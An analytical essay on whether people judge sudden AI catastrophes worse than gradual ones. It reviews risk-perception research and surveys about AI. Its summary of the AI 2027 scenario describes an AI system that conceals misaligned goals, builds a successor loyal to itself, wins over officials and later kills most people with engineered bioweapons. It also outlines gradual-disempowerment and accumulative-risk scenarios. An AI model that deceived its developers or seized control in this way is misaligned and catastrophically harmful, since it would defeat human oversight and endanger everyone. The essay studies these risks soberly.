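# Dread, suddenness and the perceived severity of sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

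## Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

People who study the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. In the version familiar from films and news reports, AI systems seize control and the decisive harm happens within a short time. In other versions, the harm builds up over years through many smaller changes, and no single moment can be identified as the point where things went wrong.

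Psychologists have found since the 1970s that some hazards alarm people far more than their death tolls would suggest, especially dreaded hazards, which seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. An abrupt AI takeover would have all of these features, while a slow loss of human influence would have them weakly or not at all. People might therefore judge the sudden catastrophe to be worse than the gradual one. That judgment could be a mistake, or it could reflect a real difference between the risks. Few researchers have asked people to compare sudden and gradual AI catastrophes, and most of the evidence comes from other hazards.

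### Four scenarios

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote an unusually detailed account of an abrupt takeover. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. One of these systems, Agent-4, comes out of training with goals other than the ones its makers intended, and it conceals this while designing a successor that will serve it. Researchers at the company notice warning signs. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and an oversight committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The successor makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals. In the story's last chapter, set in mid-2030, the AI system then in charge releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone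 carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours and drones kill the few survivors. (There is also a second ending, in which humans stay in control. The authors later added that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.)

When AI researchers warned in September 2026 that the technology might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths, in which humans either weaponise extremely powerful AI or lose control of it. Loss of control could be gradual, but most readers of that headline will probably picture it as sudden.

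*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system needs to seize anything. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well because they need people. Shoppers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and shoppers have money to spend mainly because they do useful work too. If AI systems come to do all this work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and human oversight will lose out to firms that do not, households will lose wages as their main source of income, and what people want will have less influence on what the economy produces.

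Governments are open to the same drift. A state has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them when it depends on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. That reason would be much weaker if the state lived on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to today's oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens. People also can't count on one institution to rein in another, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

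Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but their influence dwindles and elections decide little. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Extinction might follow, but the argument does not depend on it, because Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adopts much the same standard, which is met when humanity loses its say over the long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it, even if people survive and live well.

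Diffuse economic harm is less extreme. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a version of it in 2040, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, far fewer new ones have appeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. Harm of this kind is spread over hundreds of millions of people, and doctors would attribute few of their deaths to AI. On its own, it would probably not be existential either. By the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even damage to a whole civilisation is not existential if people survive, can rebuild and can recover a meaningful say in their future.

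The remaining scenario is epistemic erosion, a slow decline in a society's ability to form, share and check accurate beliefs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who, by working through a difficult diagnosis, learns about the patient and also adds a little to medicine's shared knowledge. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the patient still gets an answer, but that contribution is lost. When this happens across a profession, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and the AI's answers get worse because they draw on the same stock. In this model, collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) addresses a related worry, which is more about variety than accuracy. It uses Peterson's term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information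 available to people. When a few language models become the easiest place to look things up, people seldom come across views that those models do not repeat.

### The decisive and the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's paper supplies the usual terms for this contrast. Her decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that kill off humanity or permanently reduce its potential. She considers this the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller, less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

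The two paths differ in their causes as well as their speed. The decisive path has a single cause, a misaligned superintelligence that reaches nearly every system people rely on. Each gain in its power makes the next one easier. The accumulative path starts with many AI systems, none of them an existential threat. Each does local damage within a sector, and the damage compounds where sectors interact.

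Kasirzadeh illustrates how this could end with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. These problems, including the job losses of 2040, worsen alongside one another for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at the same time. Billions of people lose electricity and financial markets crash. Riots break out among people who, after years of fabricated news, distrust one another and their governments. States are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

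The accumulative path is slow for most of its length but ends in a crash, while gradual disempowerment can happen without one. In Kulveit and colleagues' relative version, society keeps functioning, the economy grows, and the loss of human power is complete without any event that a newspaper would report as a disaster.

Writers on AI risk do not always distinguish Kasirzadeh's account from gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, as weakening that continues until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, but illustrates it with gradual disempowerment, in which workers lose their jobs to AI until they cannot afford to live. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the two accounts separately but treats them as one class because he thinks both underestimate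 the resistance and conflict that a slow decline would provoke.

This difference matters a lot for studying how people react to slowness. A reader who finds the MISTER story terrifying may well be reacting to three continents in darkness and the wars that follow. An experiment that used the story as its "gradual" condition would therefore have a sudden catastrophe in both conditions.

### What "sudden" runs together

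Even a clear case of a sudden catastrophe is sudden only in some respects. The word "sudden" can refer to at least five properties, which can vary independently.

Speed of onset is the time between the beginning of a process and the point where its outcome is settled. This time is short in *AI 2027*, where the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027 and December is "probably the last month" in which people could still have kept control of their future.

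How quickly people die is separate from how quickly humanity loses control. In the story, almost everyone dies within hours in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the outcome was settled. The loss of control itself need not kill anyone. Gradual paths also vary in how many people die and how quickly. Relative disempowerment may involve no deaths. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and he expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. In that case, the handover would be gradual, but an enormous number of people would die within a decade or two.

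The gap between losing control and dying is an example of the third property, delay before effects appear. In the story, those years bring new medicines every week and soaring tax revenues, and people trust the machines more with each week that passes without treachery. A takeover can therefore be abrupt and still have the long delay that risk researchers more often associate with slow poisons and radiation.

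The fourth is warning, meaning the evidence of danger that people have while they can still act on it. A slow catastrophe does not necessarily give more warning than a fast one. In *AI 2027*, the danger is front-page news, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. People have the evidence but too little time to respond adequately. Gradual disempowerment might leave decades for correction, but that time helps only if somebody notices the problem. Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could cause kinds of harm that are hard even to recognise in advance, and rising prosperity would help to mask the shift.

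The last consideration is reversibility, or whether people could undo the outcome without unacceptable sacrifices. Extinction is irreversible whether it happens suddenly or gradually. Mass unemployment looks more like something a determined government could repair, and people disagree about whether gradual disempowerment would be permanent.

A finding that people are more alarmed by a "sudden" takeover does not show which of the five alarms them. Someone who fears mass death within hours and someone who fears having no time to respond might give the same survey answers, but a slower takeover would reassure only one of them.

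### Severity, probability and the test

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings from the literature: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of its consequences. Survey respondents asked which of two AI scenarios is the greater risk may answer in any of these senses. Perceived severity is narrower because it covers only how bad a person thinks an outcome would be if it happened, not how likely it is.

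Disagreements about AI are often about likelihood alone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that death by engineered plague is far less certain than the story makes it seem, especially if defenders also have powerful AI. His objection doesn't make the deaths any less bad. Similarly, someone might give an abrupt takeover a 2% chance and gradual disempowerment a 10% chance, and consider the two outcomes equally terrible. Multiplying probability by consequence makes the gradual path five times as great a risk. If she still says the takeover worries her more, the reason is something other than these estimates.

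In real cases, the speed and probability of a catastrophe tend to be correlated. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, which pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, a gradual process with a delayed onset in which some level of catastrophe is assured and the main uncertainty is how bad it will be. Anyone who reacts differently to the two could be responding to the speed or to the probability.

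A fair comparison between a sudden and a gradual scenario has to hold fixed the probability *p* that each reaches its end and the total loss *L* if it does. Psychologists can in principle use surveys and experiments to settle whether the sudden scenario then seems worse, but whether it should seem worse is a question about what it is reasonable to care about, which surveys can't answer.

It is hard to match the losses in a sudden and a gradual catastrophe. The plague in *AI 2027* and relative disempowerment are a poor pair, because nearly everyone is dead at the end of the first and alive, perhaps comfortable, at the end of the second. A better pair would have the same people die in both, within hours in one and over a decade in the other, as markets stop supplying what they need. The dates also matter, because if the sudden catastrophe ends in 2030 and the gradual one in 2050, many people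 in the gradual one live up to twenty years longer and the losses are no longer equal.

The most natural defence of fearing sudden catastrophes more is that slow ones leave time to notice and stop them. If so, a slow catastrophe is less likely to run its course, and its probability *p* should already include that advantage. When both scenarios are given the same *p*, counting the extra time as a reason to find the sudden one worse counts it twice. In ordinary life, people aren't given *p*, and someone who hears only that one danger is fast and another slow may sensibly infer that the fast one is harder to stop.

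## How dread and unknown risk are measured

Researchers who survey risk perception seldom give people a value for *p* either. They ask people to rate dozens of hazards, from skiing to nuclear power, and look for patterns in the answers. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* that it came out of attempts to understand why public perceptions of some hazards did not match the statistics. For example, people resisted nuclear power although risk assessments put it among the safer technologies.

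The terms "dread" and "unknown risk" come from the psychometric paradigm. Dread in this sense is a dimension that combines several weighted ratings, only one of which measures the feeling that the word ordinarily refers to.

### From ratings to a map

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) ran the founding study, *How safe is safe enough?*, with members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans and kept the wording as close as they could. The nine questions run roughly as follows:

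- Do people take on the risk voluntarily?
- Is death or injury immediate, or likely to occur at some later time?
- How precisely do the people exposed know the risk?
- How precisely does science know it?
- Can you avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence?
- Is the risk new or old?
- Does it kill people one at a time (chronic) or large numbers at once (catastrophic)?
- Have people learned to live with it and think about it fairly calmly, or do they feel great dread, as a gut reaction?
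- If something goes wrong, how likely is it to be fatal?

Some of the participants also judged the overall risk of each item. Researchers asked them to consider the risk of dying, give the least risky item a 10 and score the others relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky. This score is the measure of perceived risk, and researchers use the nine scales to explain it.

Unlike perceived severity, it can also reflect how likely the harm seems. The last of the nine scales is called "severity of consequences", but it measures only how likely a mishap is to kill. None of the scales measures how bad an outcome would be if it happened.

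Researchers first average each hazard's ratings on each scale across people. Suppose, in an invented example with four hazards and four scales, that three people rate their dread of a dam failure at 5, 6 and 7. Researchers enter the average, 6, in a table of hazards and scales, and the rest of the analysis ignores the differences between the three people.

| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
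|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Polluted groundwater | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cars | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The next step is to correlate each pair of scales across the hazards. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when hazards that score high on one scale also score high on the other. Every column here averages 4. On "kills many at once", the four hazards differ from that average by 1, −2, −1 and 2, and on "dreaded" they differ by 2, −1, −2 and 1. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 8. The squared differences add up to 10 on both scales, so the correlation is 8 divided by √(10 × 10), or 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for "delayed" and "unknown". The other four correlations are all 0.14 or −0.14, which is close to zero.

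So the four scales seem to contain about two pieces of information. Principal component analysis makes this precise. It first rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calls the results *z*₁ to *z*₄. It then looks for a weighted sum,

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + *w*₄*z*₄,

that varies as much as possible from hazard to hazard, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. In the example, the best weights are about 0.71 for each of the first two scales and 0 for the others. This first component has a variance of 1.8. The four rescaled columns have a variance of 1 each, or 4 in total, so the component explains 45% of it. The second component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first. It puts all its weight on "delayed" and "unknown" and explains another 40%.

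Nothing in this arithmetic refers to dread. Researchers look at which scales carry large weights and choose a name to fit, so here they would probably call the first component dread and the second unknown risk. (Strictly, factors and components are different things, but writers in this field often use the words interchangeably.)

Finally, each hazard gets a score on both components, and the two scores are its coordinates on a map. With the scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the dam failure scores +1 on dread and −1 on unknown risk, the groundwater −1 and +1, cars −1 on both, and the reactor +1 on both.

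In real ratings, most scales have some weight on both components, so researchers often rotate the axes until each scale has most of its weight on one axis. Rotation keeps the hazards in the same positions relative to one another, but it changes which direction on the map counts as "dread".

### The two dimensions

In the 1978 study, the dread dimension combined ratings of how catastrophic, fatal and dreaded a risk was. Unknown risk combined ratings of how new and involuntary the risk was, how delayed its effects were, and how poorly it was known to science or to the people exposed. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits to dread, and unobservable effects to unknown risk.

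*Rating the Risks*, an early paper that used the same 30 hazards, compared League members with students, members of the Active Club, and experts. The four groups rated the hazards similarly on the nine scales, and the same two dimensions appeared in each group's ratings. But the groups disagreed about how risky the hazards were. League members and students ranked nuclear power riskiest of the 30, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts considered it much less risky than the other groups did. The experts' judgments of risk closely followed the number of deaths per year and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. For League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted perceived risk almost perfectly.

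Experts and laypeople gave nuclear power similar ratings for dread and catastrophic potential. They apparently disagreed about its risk because experts used the word "risk" for expected deaths, while laypeople used it for something broader. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the experts were informed and the laypeople emotional, and it leaves open which usage is more reasonable.

When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study 35 years later, their ranking of hazards by perceived risk correlated 0.83 with the original, and two dimensions again explained perceived risk. But one scale, voluntariness, which belonged to unknown risk in 1978, now contributed strongly to dread.

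### Fast and slow hazards on the scales

Two of the nine questions concern time. "Chronic or catastrophic" is part of dread, and "immediate or delayed" is part of unknown risk. A slow hazard, which kills people one by one and long after exposure, should therefore score lower on dread and higher on unknown risk, like the polluted groundwater in the example.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's correlations mostly support this. Hazards that kill many people at once also got higher ratings for dread (a correlation of 0.68) and for being fatal (0.68). Delayed hazards seemed less well known to the people exposed (0.77) and newer (0.69). They also seemed less likely to be fatal (−0.62), which may be a second way that slowness lowers dread.

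However, the two questions about time are nearly independent. Delay had a correlation of only −0.34 with killing many at once, which was not statistically significant. The average ratings for five of the hazards show how the two can differ.

| Hazard | Delayed | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Fatal | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4.39 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.36 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 5.57 | 34 |
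| Motor vehicles | 2.23 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 4.68 | 50 |
| Smoking | 5.54 | 2.36 | 2.69 | 5.08 | 56 |
| X-rays | 5.74 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 3.19 | 20 |

X-rays fit the pattern expected of a slow hazard, with low dread and low perceived risk. Smoking harms people just as slowly and is barely more dreaded, but participants considered it much riskier than flying, presumably because they knew how many people it kills. The harm from nuclear power is both fairly delayed and highly catastrophic, since an accident could expose a whole region to radiation at once and cause cancers decades later.

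The published averages for all 30 hazards imply that perceived risk has a correlation of about −0.5 with delay and about 0.45 with killing many people at once. Without nuclear power, the second correlation drops to about 0.34. Both correlations have the sign one would expect if people found slow hazards less alarming, but the hazards differ in so many ways that the ratings can't separate the effect of slowness from the effect of safety. The slow hazards include food colouring, contraceptives and vaccinations, which people have other reasons to consider safe.

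The rating for motor vehicles suggests that the question is ambiguous. Most fatal crashes kill one or two people, yet participants placed cars above the middle of the scale from chronic to catastrophic. Some may have been thinking of total deaths. The question contrasts a risk that kills people one at a time with a risk that kills large numbers at once, so a hazard that kills large numbers one at a time does not fit neatly at either end. The same ambiguity would affect any comparison of sudden and gradual catastrophes with equal losses.

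### Where AI catastrophes would fall

An abrupt takeover would presumably score near the top on killing many at once, on fatality and on lack of control. It might not score low on delay, though. In *AI 2027*, people lose control about two and a half years before they die, so that scenario might be closer to nuclear power than to a plane crash on the map. Gradual disempowerment looks more like the groundwater example, because its effects would come late and many of the people exposed would not know about them.

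This is an inference from other hazards, and the scales fit gradual disempowerment badly. The questions about delay, fatality and the number killed at once only make sense for a hazard that injures or kills people. In epistemic erosion and the relative version of gradual disempowerment, perhaps nobody dies, so a respondent would have to leave those questions blank or answer them by loose analogy.

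The scales also cover only part of what "sudden" can mean. They include questions about the number of people killed at once and about delay, but not about speed of onset, warning or reversibility. The question about control is about whether "you, by personal skill or diligence" can avoid harm, not whether society has chances to correct the problem. Nobody can avoid gradual disempowerment by personal diligence, the way a careful driver might avoid a crash, but a government or an alliance of governments might be able to stop it. Someone could therefore truthfully rate both AI catastrophes as completely uncontrollable and still believe that the slow one leaves society far more chances to intervene.

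### Newer tests of the two dimensions

Thirty hazards are a small basis for a general theory of risk perception. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings for 1,004 risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, in a data set called the Basel Risk Norms. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and a separate sample of 2,360 rated them on the nine scales.

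The first component looked like dread, with high weights for dread and fatality. It correlated 0.82 with perceived risk, so it alone accounts for about 67% of the variance (0.82 squared). When Hussain and colleagues used all nine scales to predict the average perceived risk of items held back from the model, the scales explained 81.8% of the variance. The similarity between this figure and the 0.82 correlation is a coincidence. The result is very high for social science, and the other scales evidently add something to the first component.

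The second component explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not reproduce the classic unknown-risk dimension. Some of the scales that should have defined it, such as known or unknown and new or old, were related at least as strongly to the first component. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the split into dread and unknown risk may be too simple for a large set of risks. The choice of items may also partly explain the weak second component. The researchers started from a list of more than 10,000 nouns and verbs, which probably gave them a wider range of dangers than 30 technologies do, and items that differ greatly in deadliness tend to produce one dominant component.

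This weakens the prediction that slow hazards score high on unknown risk. If unknown risk is not a stable dimension, a high score on it means little, although people may still find slow hazards unfamiliar and hard to observe. The prediction that slow hazards score lower on dread does not depend on the second component.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) supports the same half of the prediction with different data. It reports separate factor analyses of how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The scales for catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the dread reaction belonged to the dread factor in all four analyses. The two scales for what scientists and the public know always belonged to unknown risk. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of the four, so studies since 1978 have now placed voluntariness in three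 different factors.

The "chronic or catastrophic" scale falls fairly consistently within the dread factor, but the position of "immediate or delayed" seems to depend on which hazards are rated and who rates them. The control and voluntariness scales also shift between factors, but this matters less for comparing a sudden AI catastrophe with a gradual one. An individual can neither choose nor personally prevent either catastrophe, so the two should score alike on those scales.

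### Objections to the method

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the paradigm, objected that averaging over people inflates the share of variance that the scales appear to explain. Suppose that half of the variance in ratings of dread comes from real differences between hazards and half from differences between people, and that the same is true of perceived risk. Suppose also that the two ratings correlate 0.9 across hazards, while the differences between people on one are unrelated to those on the other. The correlation in the raw answers is then only 0.45, so dread explains about 20% of the variance in perceived risk. Averaging over 75 people removes almost all of the variation between people and raises the explained share to about 79%, even though individual answers are no more predictable than before.

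People disagree a lot about how to rank hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when everyone puts the hazards in the same order and 0 when there is no agreement. The coefficient was between 0.24 and 0.42 on eight of the nine scales.

Defenders can reply that averages are the right data for a question about hazards, such as why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays. For that purpose, differences between individuals are noise, and it makes sense to average them out. I see nothing wrong with this reply for questions of that kind.

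Patterns in average ratings across hazards may not hold among individuals. Even if hazards that kill many at once get higher average ratings for risk, the people who see an AI takeover as most catastrophic may not be the ones who fear it most. The study of COVID-19 and mpox comes closer to testing claims about individuals. Each of its analyses concerned a single disease or vaccine, so the correlations had to come from differences between respondents.

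Another objection is that an analysis can only find dimensions covered by the scales researchers choose. Clahsen and colleagues mention a recurring third dimension in this research, the number of people exposed. It could hardly have emerged in 1978, because none of the nine scales covered it. Irreversibility may likewise matter a great deal to people without showing up as a dimension. The choice of questions also affects the size of the dimensions. If a researcher includes several questions that mean almost the same thing, the answers will correlate and produce a large component, whether or not it matters much to anyone.

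Hussain and colleagues used word embeddings to test how much the usual scales leave out. An embedding represents a word's meaning as a long list of numbers, which a computer learns from how people use the word. Their best single embedding came from a game of free association, in which people read a word and write down what comes to mind. It explained 74.9% of the variance in perceived risk, compared with 81.8% for the nine scales, and the two together explained 91.0%. The scales had missed some of the words' emotional tone and some of the effect of how common and familiar the words are. The scales that researchers chose in the 1970s therefore capture most of the variation in perceived risk, but not all of it. Embeddings of single words would not reveal what people think about the speed of a complicated scenario.

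For explaining fear of sudden catastrophes, the most serious objection is that a dread rating may simply restate perceived risk. If people call a hazard risky because it frightens them, their dread ratings will predict their risk ratings without explaining them. Fatality ratings have a similar problem in studies that define risk as the risk of dying.

In the Basel Risk Norms, different people rated risk and dread, so the correlation between the two can't come from individuals trying to keep their own answers consistent. It could still arise if both groups took their questions to mean roughly "how scary is this?"

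Replacing the dread question with more factual scales, such as the number of people a hazard kills at once, may not remove the influence of fear. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The figures are not fully comparable, because "prompt" excludes later cancers, which respondents may have counted. Even so, some people may have imagined enormous accidents because they already feared nuclear power, rather than fearing it because they imagined such accidents. Ratings collected at one time cannot show which came first. To find out, a researcher would have to change how a hazard kills, keep the number of deaths the same, and see whether people's judgments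 change.

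## What surveys show about AI risks

Surveys about AI ask people to rate it as they already picture it and do not vary how the hazard kills. The answers can show whether AI has the profile of a dreaded hazard and whether people give slow AI harms milder ratings than abrupt ones. Most of the ratings concern everyday AI products or one-line statements about the future, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would rate full catastrophe scenarios.

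### Generative AI among other digital hazards

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. The participants rated the riskiness of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on nine scales. The dread score averages five of these scales: whether the harm is uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary, and whether many people are exposed. The unknown-risk score averages the other four: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, and how little workers and experts know about it.

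| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk and was the only hazard above the middle of that scale. Its dread score was also above the middle, which put it in the high-dread, high-unknown quarter of the map. Hazards in that quarter usually alarm people, but participants considered only internet browsing less risky than generative AI.

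The label "high dread" overstates AI's score of 4.39 on a seven-point scale. AI ranked fourth of seven hazards on dread, and all seven scores lie within one point of each other. Still, AI's low perceived risk is hard to explain by dread alone, since credential theft scored almost the same on dread and 2.4 points higher on risk. Across the other six hazards, average dread and average risk correlate at about 0.91, and a straight line fitted to them would put AI's perceived risk at about 5.8. Adding AI lowers the correlation to 0.75. With AI included, removing internet browsing lowers it further to 0.38, so seven hazards are too few to say much about the general relationship.

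The choice of items offers a simpler explanation. Malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft are attacks, which are harmful by definition. People choose to browse, share information and use generative AI because they benefit from it, and these three activities had the lowest risk ratings. Carbone and colleagues described generative AI to participants as technology that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT among the examples. Someone reading that would probably think of a chatbot, and few people expect a chatbot to steal their money. Perceived risk also reflects how likely harm seems, and most office workers see phishing emails far more often than they see an AI system do damage.

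Participants who dreaded a hazard more also tended to rate it as riskier, with correlations from 0.26 for social media to 0.47 for generative AI. Dread therefore accounts for about 22% of the differences between people in how risky they find AI, and for less with every other hazard. This may be an overestimate, because the same people rated both dread and risk, unlike in the Basel Risk Norms. Unknown risk was almost uncorrelated with the perceived risk of AI (−0.05).

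Dread helps to explain which workers find AI risky, but not why they rank AI below phishing. This weakens any simple claim that dread drives perceived risk, but doesn't refute it, since a person can find something fairly dreadful and still think it unlikely to hurt them.

Ignorance about computers does not seem to explain why people find AI unfamiliar. Carbone and colleagues sorted the participants into four overlapping groups by their answers. The group with the highest self-rated expertise gave AI an unknown-risk score of 4.1, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 for the other six hazards. If the same holds for AI catastrophes, people may give any scenario involving AI a higher baseline score for unknown risk, whether it is sudden or gradual.

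The study's dread score includes a question about how many people are exposed to a hazard, but not the classic question about whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. A sudden takeover and a gradual loss of human influence would both expose everyone, so the score would not capture one of the main differences between them.

### Seventy-one statements about the next decade

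A larger German survey covered outcomes closer to the four catastrophe scenarios. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,100 people to match the German population and showed each person 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71. Each statement began "In 10 years, AI ...", and the endings ranged from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". About 230 people rated each statement.

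The participants judged how likely each development was, how great a risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative "assuming this development comes true". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. (They also asked about the risk to society but dropped that question from the analysis, because the answers were almost the same as those about personal risk.)

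The last question comes closest to measuring perceived severity because it takes the outcome as given, but it covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. None of the questions measured worry.

Across the 71 statements, average ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.15, not statistically significant). Developments that people considered more negative got higher risk ratings, with a correlation of −0.80 between risk and value. These participants seem to have rated risk mostly by how much they disliked the idea, so it would be a mistake to read their ratings as probability multiplied by harm.

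"Destroys humanity" had a personal risk rating of 42, ranking 28th of the 71 statements. It scored lower than "destroys many jobs" (49), "controls what messages we receive" (56) and "can no longer be controlled by humans" (57). Criminals misusing AI was rated the riskiest, at 68.

These ratings are weak evidence against the idea that people find abrupt catastrophes worse, because they are a poor guide to what people think of extinction. Participants gave the destruction of humanity an average value of −43, almost exactly the value they gave to AI causing personal loneliness. The scale had six options, scored as −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100. If everyone had chosen one of the two most negative options, the average would have been −60 or lower, so a good many people must have given the destruction of humanity a milder or even positive rating.

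Nobody knows why they did. Some may have refused to take a premise seriously because they found it absurd. Others may have answered quickly. Half of the participants finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as quick, heuristic evaluations. Some answers to the risk question were strange too. "Threatens my private future" got a personal risk rating of 14, half the rating for "increases social justice" (28).

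The statements also don't specify how quickly the catastrophe happens. "Destroys humanity" would describe both engineered plagues that kill nearly everyone in an afternoon and a decline that takes most of a decade. "Can no longer be controlled by humans" could describe either a coup or a slow handover.

### How AI researchers rated the same statements

The same team put the 71 statements to 119 academics who research AI, most of them working in Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers with those of the German public. Overall, the academics considered the developments more likely, more useful and less risky than the public did. The size of the gap varies by statement, as the averages for six of them show.

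| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| divides society | 42 | 44 | 47 | 58 | −40 | −78 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | −34 | 3 |
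| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 | 40 | 18 | −44 | −48 |
| makes society lazy | 27 | −4 | 38 | 10 | −36 | −27 |

Only about 25 academics rated each statement. If their answers vary as much on single statements as they do overall, their average for a statement has a margin of error of roughly 25 points in either direction. The smaller differences in the table, such as the gap in the personal risk of extinction (42 against 31), could therefore easily be due to chance.

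The academics were much more confident than the public that AI will not destroy humanity within ten years. They also rated that outcome as far more negative than the public did, according to the paper's table of averages, although the paper's text says the opposite. On the table's figures, laypeople think extinction is more likely than experts do, but they don't think it is worse.

The disagreements between the public and the academics do not correspond to the speed of the harm, so they do not show that films have led the public to overestimate the chance of a sudden catastrophe. The public also gave much higher ratings than the academics to the likelihood of loneliness and a lazy society, which are both slow harms. On social division, another slow harm, the two groups agreed about likelihood, but the academics were more negative.

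The public and the academics both considered job losses likely and gave them similar ratings for personal risk, but the public judged them clearly negative, while the academics' average was close to neutral. Perhaps the academics expect the economy to gain from automation, or expect other people to lose their jobs. Either way, the two groups seem to disagree less about the facts than about what counts as a loss and for whom.

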